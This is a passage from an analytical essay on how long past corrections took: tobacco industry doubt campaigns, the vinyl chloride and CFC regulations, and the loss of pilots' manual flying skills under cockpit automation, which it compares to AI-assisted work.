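Britain's Royal College of Physicians published a report against smoking in 1962, and the US Surgeon General followed in January 1964. By then researchers had completed seven large studies that followed people over time. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* reports that smokers in these studies, taken together, died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), a federal judge's ruling against the cigarette companies, finds that scientific consensus came only with the 1964 report. Strong evidence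 therefore came 25 years after Müller's paper and 14 years after the studies of 1950.

### The Plaza Hotel meeting

In December 1953, before there was a scientific consensus, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the new research. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to 14 December and names Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco, as the organiser. PBS's *A Council of War* dates it to 15 December. The companies hired Hill & Knowlton, a leading public relations firm.

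*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John Hill, who ran Hill & Knowlton, persuaded tobacco executives that it would be better to support science than to shun it. Paying for research made the companies look responsible and implied that the existing studies had not settled the question. The result was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill's firm ran.

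The companies also agreed not to advertise their cigarettes as less dangerous than a competitor's. A company with a safer product would normally gain by drawing attention to the danger. Leaded petrol became much easier to remove once car makers and lead companies wanted different things, and the cigarette makers agreed at the start to prevent such a split among themselves.

On 4 January 1954 tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in newspapers across the country. In it, the companies claimed that smoking had not been proved to cause lung cancer, that cigarettes were not injurious to health, and that more research was needed. The industry kept to this position for more than forty years, according to *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the appeal from Kessler's decision.

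People inside the companies were much less doubtful. Kessler found that the companies already knew of many cancer-causing substances in cigarette smoke when they published the Frank Statement. According to PBS, Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, concluded in a July 1963 memo that the Surgeon General's committee would very probably find that cigarettes caused cancer.

Kessler's findings followed a nine-month trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits. The companies appealed on points of law, but their lawyer told the appeal court that they had not challenged any finding of fact. However, Kessler ruled that the government had failed to prove its allegation that the companies deliberately held back designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

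### Doubt as a strategy

In a 1969 document quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts that the public already believed. Three years later, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobbying organisation, called the industry's approach "a holding strategy" in a memo also quoted by SourceWatch. He described it as creating doubt about the health charge without denying it, defending people's right to smoke and calling for more research.

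The cigarette companies only needed smokers and politicians to think it was still an open question whether smoking was safe. The US Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief to the Supreme Court, quotes a Philip Morris executive who said the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". Calls for more research can continue indefinitely, because some uncertainty always remains. Kehoe had set similar terms for lead in 1925, but his side controlled nearly all the data, whereas the cigarette companies had to make a large amount of independent evidence look inadequate.

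Tobacco companies did this partly by funding their own research. Company lawyers directed some of the programmes and chose projects likely to give favourable results. The companies then cited the findings as independent, without mentioning that they had paid for them.

The delay caused by the strategy is difficult to estimate. Cigarette consumption per American adult fell by about 9% between 1952 and 1954, as news of the cancer studies spread, then recovered and peaked in 1963. The companies' reassurances probably contributed to the recovery, but so did the new filter cigarettes, which many smokers assumed were safer. Addiction would have slowed the decline even if the companies had been honest.

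### Weak rules and "light" cigarettes

The first binding rule came in 1965, only eighteen months after the Surgeon General's report, when Congress required packets to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The Federal Trade Commission had wanted warnings in advertisements too, but the same law prevented it from requiring them until 1969. *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought*, a document from the late 1960s, describes manufacturers as deeply concerned about what would happen when that protection expired. It also quotes a distributor who complained that people were believing the health authorities' "wild statistical claims" and that sales were falling in some areas.

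From 1967, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements also had to give time to messages against smoking, and consumption fell. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. The ban also removed most of these messages, and consumption rose slightly for two years.

Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965 but for many years relied on voluntary agreements for packet warnings and much other marketing. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a major British tobacco company, which shows that companies knew such agreements were ineffective and promoted them to avoid binding rules.

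Low-tar cigarettes were another apparent correction that did little. Companies marketed them to smokers worried about their health, but by the early 1970s the companies knew that these cigarettes were unlikely to help. Smokers made up for getting less nicotine from each puff by taking more puffs, inhaling more deeply or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers. They took in about as much tar as before, and some who might have quit switched to low-tar brands instead.

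### Personal choice and dependence

The companies' other main defence was that adults were free to take risks with their own health. This argument was persuasive because people enjoyed smoking, nobody forced them to do it, and many voters disliked the idea of a government telling them what to do.

But the argument conflicted with the companies' campaign of doubt, because an adult can hardly make an informed choice about a danger that the seller denies. Nicotine addiction also made the choice less free than it looked. Yeaman's 1963 memo had described the business as selling "nicotine, an addictive drug". *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* confirms that company officials wrote about addiction explicitly. Yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

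Most new smokers were under 18, and many later regretted starting. In a 2015 US government survey, about two-thirds of adult smokers said they wanted to stop and more than half had tried in the past year, but only about 7% had recently succeeded. The fact that people kept smoking was therefore poor evidence that they were content to smoke, let alone that smoking was harmless.

### Harm to bystanders

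In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published a study that had followed 91,540 non-smoking wives in Japan for 14 years. Women whose husbands smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of women whose husbands did not smoke. Later studies estimated that living with a smoker raises the risk by only 20–30%. This is much smaller than the risk to smokers, but it had a large effect on the law because people who inhaled someone else's smoke had not chosen to.

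The movement against smoking in public places began before Hirayama's study. Minnesota had required non-smoking areas in 1975, when many people regarded smoke mainly as a nuisance. Evidence that it caused cancer gave non-smokers a much stronger case and gave employers a reason to fear lawsuits. The evidence also allowed people who believed in personal freedom to support restrictions.

The tobacco companies wrote in internal documents that public opinion about second-hand smoke could determine whether the industry survived. They set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund studies that would appear independent, and Philip Morris worked to delay the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment. The agency finished it in December 1992 and classified second-hand smoke as a cause of human cancer.

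By then smoking bans were already spreading. In 1990 Congress extended a ban to nearly all domestic flights. California ended smoking in most indoor workplaces in 1995 and in bars in 1998. Ireland banned it in workplaces nationwide, including pubs, in 2004, and England followed in 2007. These laws protected bystanders and helped some smokers stop by making smoking less convenient and less normal.

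Federal control of the product itself took longer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it the power. Congress gave the agency that power in June 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. Even then, the law did not allow it to ban cigarettes or to require companies to remove all the nicotine.

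### The fall in smoking

US government surveys show a long, fairly steady decline:

| Year | Measure | Adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Congress requires warnings on packets | 42% |
| 1970 | Congress passes the broadcast advertising ban | 37% |
| 1990 | Congress bans smoking on nearly all domestic flights | 26% |
| 1995 | California bans smoking in most indoor workplaces | 25% |
| 2009 | The FDA gains authority over tobacco | 21% |
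| 2024 | | about 10% |

No single measure stands out, and the table leaves out taxes, which also made people smoke less. Smoking fell similarly in Britain, where 80% of men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30% by 2005 (Kinlen 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). In 2024, about 11% of all British adults smoked.

Information clearly contributed to the decline in smoking. Many of the doctors in Doll and Hill's study quit once they saw the results, and *Tobacco smoking and the British doctors' cohort* credits the early findings with a large influence on the decline. But proof alone does not seem to have been enough, since a quarter of American adults still smoked a generation after the evidence became strong.

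The date of effective correction depends on how large a fall in smoking counts. A 37% fall, like the one in blood lead, would take the 1965 smoking rate of 42.4% to 26.7%, which the US reached in about 1990. By that measure, the correction lag since Müller's paper was about 51 years. Strong evidence took the first half of that time to arrive. Congress passed a rule within two years of getting that evidence, but for nearly all the remaining time the rules were too weak to bring smoking down quickly.

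Deaths took even longer to fall. The lung cancer death rate among American men did not peak until about 1990, although men had been giving up smoking since the 1960s. Because lung cancer takes years to develop, the benefit of quitting was slow to show in the death rate, as the harm of smoking had been.

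## Vinyl chloride and CFCs: corrections that came quickly

Some corrections take much less than half a century. American regulators cut the amount of vinyl chloride that plastics workers could legally breathe by 99.8%, and the new limit took effect 14 months after the first public report of deaths. Governments agreed to cut CFCs, which thin the ozone layer, 13 years after chemists first suggested the danger. How fast these corrections look depends on the date we count from, especially for vinyl chloride.

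### What the companies knew about vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas that manufacturers turn into PVC, the plastic used in pipes, flooring and window frames. World output grew from 450 tonnes in 1933 to about 7 million tonnes in 1971. *Vinyl chloride*, a chapter by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues in the second *Late lessons* volume, dates the first evidence of lasting harm to 1949, when Soviet scientists reported liver inflammation in 15 of 48 exposed workers. Soviet factories later improved their equipment, and by 1966 vinyl chloride levels in their air had fallen from 40 parts per million (ppm) to between 4 and 15.

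The chemical makers' trade association had set the American limit at 500 ppm in 1954, based on a single study of guinea pigs. In May 1959 V. K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, wrote privately to another manufacturer, B. F. Goodrich, that 500 ppm would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. Dow published its animal results in 1961, and its toxicologists recommended a limit of 50 ppm. A voluntary standards body proposed the same limit in 1965 but postponed the change after 50 companies objected.

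The next sign should have been hard to miss because the disease was so rare. In 1964 John Creech, a doctor who examined workers at Goodrich's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, found four with acroosteolysis, in which the bones of the fingers painfully dissolve. Goodrich called in Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's chief scientist, who said the disease was entirely new among workers. The company's medical director then asked a doctor at another plant to look for cases "as quietly as possible". By 1966 the companies had privately learned that 6% of the workers who cleaned the vats had the disease. In 1969 university researchers paid by the trade association advised keeping vinyl chloride below 50 ppm. The association's health committee accepted their report only after it was reworded to call the cause unknown.

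In May 1970 P. L. Viola, an Italian company doctor, told a congress in Houston that rats breathing 30,000 ppm of vinyl chloride had developed tumours. Few workers breathed nearly that much, but Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, then tested lower doses, partly with European manufacturers' money. By November 1972 he had found cancers in animals at 250 ppm, half the American limit. American and European companies signed an agreement to keep his results secret. At a meeting in Washington, a representative of the British company ICI would not discuss them until everyone had cleared the tables of note paper. In July 1973, company representatives told US government health officials about Viola's findings but not Maltoni's.

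### Four cases of a very rare cancer

On 22 January 1974 Goodrich told the government, and the next day the public, that three Louisville workers had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer of the blood vessels. Most accounts credit Creech with noticing the pattern, but the University of Louisville's *UofL experts at the forefront of vinyl chloride health issues research* (2024) credits local surgeons. A fourth case soon followed. According to the CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974), all four men had worked in the same section of the plant for at least 14 years before they fell ill.

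The whole United States had only about 25 such cases a year. The section employed about 270 people, the country had roughly 205 million, and doctors had diagnosed the four cases over 6.3 years. If the workers had faced only the average American's risk, the expected number of cases would have been:

25 × (270 ÷ 205,000,000) × 6.3 ≈ 0.0002

The actual number was about 20,000 times higher. This calculation is crude, because middle-aged men may have a higher risk than the average person, and more than 270 people must have worked in the section over the years. But even if the expected number were a hundred times larger, it would be only 0.02. People could therefore see without a large study that something in the plant was probably causing the cancer.

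The companies' secrecy had worked. On 9 February the CDC report still described the Italian animal experiments as using concentrations far above those likely in industry, which was true of Viola's work but not of Maltoni's. Six days later, Maltoni presented his results at a hearing of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which the government had set up only in 1971. On 5 April OSHA cut the limit from 500 to 50 ppm. In May Maltoni reported that rats exposed to 50 ppm also developed cancer, and OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm, starting in April 1975.

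The industry said this was impossible. Soffritti and colleagues report that it forecast costs of up to $90 billion and the loss of two million jobs, while a later note to the CDC report cites an industry-sponsored estimate of more than $25 billion. These forecasts were roughly 90 to 320 times the actual cost, which was about $278 million. The industry also sued, and lost in January 1975. Within a year a large manufacturer had developed a closed system that kept nearly all the gas away from workers, and it made a substantial profit licensing the system to competitors.

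The length of the lag depends heavily on which warning counts:

| Warning | Who knew | Time until the 1 ppm limit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liver inflammation in Soviet workers, 1949 | Readers of Soviet research | 26 years |
| Rowe's letter, May 1959 | Dow and Goodrich | 16 years |
| Viola's rats, May 1970 | Cancer researchers | 5 years |
| Maltoni's results, November 1972 | The companies | 2 years 5 months |
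| Goodrich's announcement, January 1974 | Everyone | 1 year 2 months |

The correction lag was about five years counting from Viola's talk, the first credible warning about cancer, and 26 years counting from the first credible warning about liver damage in general. The 14 months after Goodrich's announcement mostly show how fast a government could decide once it had the facts.

Exposure fell greatly in North America and western Europe once factories adopted closed systems, but Soffritti and colleagues think workers in poorer countries with older equipment probably still breathe high concentrations. Past exposure also kept causing cancers. An industry register recorded 103 cases of liver angiosarcoma among vinyl chloride workers in various countries between 1974 and 1983.

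### A warning based on theory

The warning about CFCs came before anyone had observed any harm. CFCs do not burn, are not very poisonous and hardly react with anything, which made them popular in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported finding them throughout the atmosphere, and saw no conceivable hazard. In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued in *Nature* that their stability was the problem. Nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) can then destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

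Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more of both.

Oregon passed a law against CFC spray cans in 1975. The United States banned most of them in 1978, and Sweden adopted a ban at about the same time. These rules were easy to accept because spray cans were a large but inessential use of CFCs, and manufacturers could switch to cheap hydrocarbon gases or pumps. Many Americans had already stopped buying the cans.

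Uses of CFCs that the bans did not cover kept growing, and by 1987 world production of the two main CFCs was back to about its 1974 level. Meanwhile, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual loss of ozone from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984.

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay fell steeply every spring, and that the springtime level had dropped by more than a third since the 1960s. Ground measurements at the station went back to 1957. American satellites had also recorded very low values, but the data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors. No model had predicted the hole, because the models left out reactions on the surface of polar cloud particles.

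Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole, so the rule came slightly before the proof, as it had with lead in 1973. An expedition was still flying instruments into the hole when the negotiators met. Two weeks after the signing, it reported that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide (the ClO above) was highest.

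CFC production began its lasting fall in about 1989, so the correction lag was about 15 years, roughly a quarter of the American lag for leaded petrol.

### Recovery takes longer than correction

The ozone layer has not yet recovered. NASA notes that chlorine and bromine from these chemicals can stay in the atmosphere for decades to centuries. Their levels over Antarctica did not peak until about 2000, and have since fallen about a third of the way back to what they were before the ozone hole appeared.

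A United Nations-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Antarctic date is 79 years after the Montreal Protocol. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and leaks of chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

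Recovery is also hard to see from one year to the next, and a single bad year can make the treaty look like a failure. The 2025 ozone hole was small, but NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, reported in November that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The cause was an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that keeps cold air over Antarctica. If chlorine had still been at its 2000 level, the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

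### A distinctive sign of harm

Vinyl chloride caused a cancer that is otherwise very rare, and that discovery led to a new limit within months. It may also cause more common cancers, but the argument over those lasted for decades. The International Agency for Research on Cancer linked it to brain and lung cancer in 1979. In 1991, an industry-funded study found more brain cancers than expected among exposed workers, but two of its authors withdrew that conclusion two years later at the industry's request. The same companies were still disputing the link in court in 2010.

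Even the liver cancers would not have shown up in overall death rates. A study commissioned by the industry in 1974 found that vinyl chloride workers died at only 75% of the rate for American men. Soffritti and colleagues explain that workers are healthier than the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and that the study missed about three-quarters of the workers with the longest exposure. When an independent researcher looked only at people exposed for more than 15 years, he found 57% more cancer deaths than expected. It is therefore much easier to overlook or deny a harm that makes a common problem somewhat more common, as weaker judgement would.

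A distinctive sign of harm was not sufficient for a quick correction, nor always necessary. Acroosteolysis was very distinctive, but the companies kept it quiet for years. The first CFC bans came a decade before anybody had seen the ozone hole. The hole was a striking sign of damage and probably hastened the later phase-out, but it did not point to one cause as clearly as the liver cancers did.

### Few producers and available substitutes

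Fairly few chemical companies made vinyl chloride and CFCs, so regulators had few factories to inspect. But a few large companies also dominated the sale of cigarettes and lead additives, and a small group can keep a secret more easily than a large one. Having few producers probably made enforcement quicker without making the companies more willing to accept a rule.

Whether companies could stay in business after the correction seems to have mattered more. PVC makers kept their product and changed only how they made it, and CFC makers could sell the replacements. For makers of lead additives or cigarettes, correction meant selling less of their main product.

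Replacements can cause harm of their own. The replacements for CFCs included HFCs, which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission points out in *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Governments did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016.

Historians disagree about how much credit the CFC companies deserve. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop if credible evidence showed a threat to health, much the same offer that Kehoe had made for lead. DuPont then opposed the aerosol bans, but it began to support international limits in 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that this was good business, because a treaty would create a market for more expensive substitutes and bind foreign competitors too. Edward Parson's history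 *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to expert panels set up under the treaty, in which engineers from companies that used CFCs found ways to do without them. Both may be right, since Maxwell and Briscoe mainly explain why DuPont backed a treaty, and Parson why the phase-out then went so fast. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in about 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, which suggests that the threat of regulation led to substitutes as much as substitutes led to regulation.

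The vinyl chloride record is also contested. Most of the companies' internal papers became known through the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner. Philip Scranton, a historian working for chemical companies in a lawsuit, attacked their methods in 2004. Soffritti later ran the research institute that Maltoni had led, so his chapter is not neutral either. But the dispute is mostly about motives, while the lags in the table depend on dated letters, talks and meetings.

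### Continuous measurement and the power to act

Without nearly thirty years of readings from the same place, Farman's team could not have shown that the low ozone values were new. Measurement also helps to police the treaty. In November 2026 its members discussed a gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, and the amount that scientists find in the air. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but members at the same meeting could not agree on how to fill gaps in the monitoring network.

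Vinyl chloride had no such record. When British factories began checking their air after Goodrich's announcement, their instruments were accurate only to about 200 ppm, and they took readings irregularly. Within a few years they could measure 1 ppm and monitored the air continuously. Good measurement helped enforce the new limit but had played little part in discovering the harm.

In both cases, an authority already had the legal power to act. OSHA was three years old when Goodrich made its announcement, and American regulators could use existing laws on toxic substances and consumer products against CFC spray cans. The Surgeon General had no such power over leaded petrol in 1925. Vinyl chloride workers were also lucky in their timing. The court that upheld the vinyl chloride rule in 1975 accepted that the right limit was still in scientific dispute, and let OSHA rely on the evidence from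 animals. In 1980, however, the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's 1 ppm limit for benzene and required the agency to show a significant risk before setting such limits.

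## Airline pilots: loss of manual flying skill under automation

Unlike leaded petrol or cigarettes, automation in airliners has made people safer. But it leaves pilots with little practice at flying by hand, so they may be rusty on the rare occasions when they have to take over. This is the past case closest in mechanism to AI, and researchers have begun to look for a similar loss of skill in doctors and programmers who use AI tools.

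A modern airliner's autopilot steers, its autothrottle controls engine power, and its flight management computer navigates along a route the pilots have entered. Together, these systems can fly the aircraft from just after take-off until it lands.

### The warning of 1980

In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a June 1980 paper for NASA, Wiener and Curry argued that the question had become whether engineers should automate a cockpit task, rather than whether they could. They suspected that automation might already have gone too far.

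Copilots on large jets with sophisticated automation often became captains on smaller jets without it, and airline instructors reported that some of them had become noticeably worse at flying. One training manager wrote that good copilots showed "inactivity or complacency" after only eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. The manager's airline had doubled part of the training for copilots moving from the L-1011 to the older Boeing 707.

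Wiener and Curry noted that nobody had yet blamed an accident on this loss of proficiency. They also listed open questions, including how fast manual skills fade and how often pilots must practise to keep them. Some instructors were already asking copilots to switch off the automation for a while before retraining, which they thought would remedy the problem. Many pilots were doing so without being asked.

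Airlines had good reasons to keep automating. Wiener and Curry credited an automatic alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain. Automation also saved fuel, and a 3% fuel saving could have raised one large airline's profits by 23%.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Three years later, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why a person who only monitors a machine is badly prepared to take over from it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants but also draws on aviation. She argued that designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, and then leave the operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually include dealing with emergencies.

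Physical skills fade without use, especially the ability to judge the timing and size of corrections, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. But operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than normal.

They also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time for this.

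Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. Wiener and Curry described an accident in which monitoring failed. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a faulty indicator light, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the ground.

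Bainbridge expected the problem to get worse with time. The people monitoring the first automated plants relied on their experience of running plants by hand, which their successors would not have. She suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in.

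She based her argument on psychology and on studies of industrial operators, and did not measure how much skill pilots had lost. Good measurements came about thirty years later.

### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours each. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours. All had learned to fly and navigate without automation, but only two still at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off, and none practised the older method of navigating by radio beacons.

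The researchers switched various systems off and counted errors large enough to matter, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Some of the results were:

| Task | Skill tested | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course during arrival | Hand-flying | 1 of 48 |
| Keeping to assigned speeds during arrival | Hand-flying | 7 of 48 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | Navigation | 4 of 16 |
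| Identifying the point at which to abandon the approach | Navigation | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | Navigation | 3 of 16 |
| Turning to the right heading after abandoning the approach | Navigation | 6 of 16 |

Flying by hand made the pilots only a little worse at meeting assigned speeds during arrival, since they had missed 4 of 48 with the autopilot on. They had more trouble with speed in the busy minutes after abandoning an approach. Their navigation was much weaker, and only one pilot completed that part of the test without a significant error. Nearly all could still work the radio equipment, but they made mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

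The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. When all the airspeed readings became inaccurate, every pilot said something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 flew on until the control column began to shake, a warning that the aircraft is about to stall (lose lift because it is flying too slowly or with its nose too high). Half of them set off this warning 4 to 13 times.

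Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills, like tying shoelaces or riding a bicycle, tend to last once people have learned them well. Thinking skills need more regular use. About every two minutes, the researchers had asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when it was not. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the variation). This fits the idea that pilots keep their skills by following what the automation does, but weaker pilots may simply be more easily distracted.

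The study has other limits. The sample of sixteen volunteers was small, and nobody had tested them before they started using automation, so Casner and colleagues inferred the decline rather than measuring it. The copilot in the simulator was also told not to point out mistakes, some of which a colleague would have caught on a real flight.

Hand-flying skill can also fade. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Casner's team counted only large errors, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots drifted on average, which can reveal smaller losses.

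Pilots may not notice that their manual flying skills are declining. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*, a 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes a 2010 study in which 30 experienced American airline pilots flew a series of manoeuvres on basic instruments. They needed 4 points out of 5 to meet the official standard, but their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2. Yet according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, so asking users whether a tool has weakened their skills is a poor way to find out.

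### Safer flights and rustier pilots

Flying became much safer over the same period. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, calls it undeniable that new cockpit technology has reduced the rate of fatal accidents. It cites Airbus figures comparing successive generations of aircraft. Newer aircraft also have better engines and other improvements, so not all of the improvement in safety is due to automation, but hardly anyone in aviation wants to return to less automated cockpits.

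Some simple arithmetic shows how flying can get safer while pilots get worse at emergencies. Suppose that *r* accidents per million flights happen for reasons unrelated to a pilot taking over from the automation, that pilots have to take over suddenly on *h* flights per million, and that a fraction *f* of those takeovers end in a crash. Then:

accidents per million flights = *r* + *h* × *f*

The following numbers are invented. Older aircraft have 10 accidents per million flights. Automated aircraft have 1 accident per million flights that doesn't involve a pilot takeover (*r* = 1), and pilots have to take over 100 times per million flights (*h* = 100). If pilots stay in practice, 0.5% of takeovers end in a crash, which brings the total to 1.5 accidents per million flights. If they get rusty and 1% end in a crash, the total is 2. Rusty pilots are then twice as likely to crash when they take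 over, but automated aircraft still have one-fifth as many accidents as older ones.

The harm is the difference between 2 accidents per million flights and the 1.5 there would be if pilots had kept all their old skills, but people naturally compare 2 with 10 and conclude that all is well. No airline flies the same automated aircraft with pilots who have kept those skills. Even if one did, the difference would be hard to detect. Over ten million flights it would be 20 accidents instead of 15, and a count of 20 typically varies by four or five through chance alone.

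Asiana flight 214 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013. US investigators concluded that the crew had misunderstood the automation, let the speed fall because they were not monitoring it properly, and failed to abandon the landing correctly. RASG-PA interprets their report as also blaming a lack of manual flying skill, but cautions that one extreme case may not show a statistical link.

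Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. French investigators found that the pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude. This suggests that they had never learned the skill, rather than that they had lost it through using automation.

### Sixteen years to a report, 33 to a rule

In April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after the crew and the autopilot had been working against each other. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then began a broad review. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the resulting report, was mainly about pilots not understanding what the automation was doing, and less about loss of manual flying skill.

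The team acknowledged that highly automated aircraft generally had a better safety record than their predecessors, but it found that the usual ways of assessing safety often missed weaknesses that could lead to an accident. It recommended that the FAA and the industry systematically collect data on errors and near misses, and use them to check whether changes in design or training had worked. This would have been a good way to detect a harm hidden by a falling accident rate.

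The FAA issued its first safety alert specifically about manual flying, *Manual Flight Operations*, on 4 January 2013. The alert reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged, but did not require, airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued similar advice that April.

A binding rule followed in November 2013, but mainly in response to a different problem, pilots' handling of stalls. In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed shortly before it was due to land at Buffalo, in New York state. Fifty people died, one of them on the ground (Lowy, 2016, *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp*). Neither pilot had noticed the speed falling, and when the control column shook, the captain pulled it back instead of pushing it forward. In 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to require better training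 in avoiding and recovering from stalls.

The FAA's rule *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) required airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight, departures and arrivals on instruments, and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. The FAA had identified 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that such training might have prevented or made less severe. The rule took effect in March 2014, but airlines had five more years to comply with the training requirements. It did not require pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights.

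Counting from Wiener and Curry's paper, the intervals were:

| Date | Measure | Binding | Time since June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | Human factors report | No | 16 years |
| January 2013 | Safety alert on manual flying | No | 32 years 7 months |
| November 2013 | Training rule published | Yes | 33 years 5 months |
| March 2019 | Deadline for the new training | Yes | 38 years 9 months |
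| November 2022 | Circular on flightpath management | No | 42 years 5 months |

The 2013 rule was the first binding one aimed at weak manual flying skills, though the FAA says it has always required pilots to train and pass tests in manual flying. The stall accidents probably did more to bring the rule about than the evidence of fading skill, much as lead was removed from petrol partly because catalytic converters needed unleaded fuel.

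### What the auditors found

In January 2016 the Office of Inspector General reported on how well the FAA was ensuring that pilots kept their skills. Its auditors visited nine airlines chosen at random from 81. Senior FAA officials told them that automation was used for about 90% of flight time, but that nobody had confirmed this estimate with an industry-wide analysis. Only two of the nine airlines had used their own data to find out how often pilots used the autopilot.

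Two of the airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of them told pilots to use "the highest level of automation" and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its managers said they rarely or never encountered such environments. Because the sample was so small, the share of all 81 airlines that discouraged manual flying could have been from about 3% to 60%.

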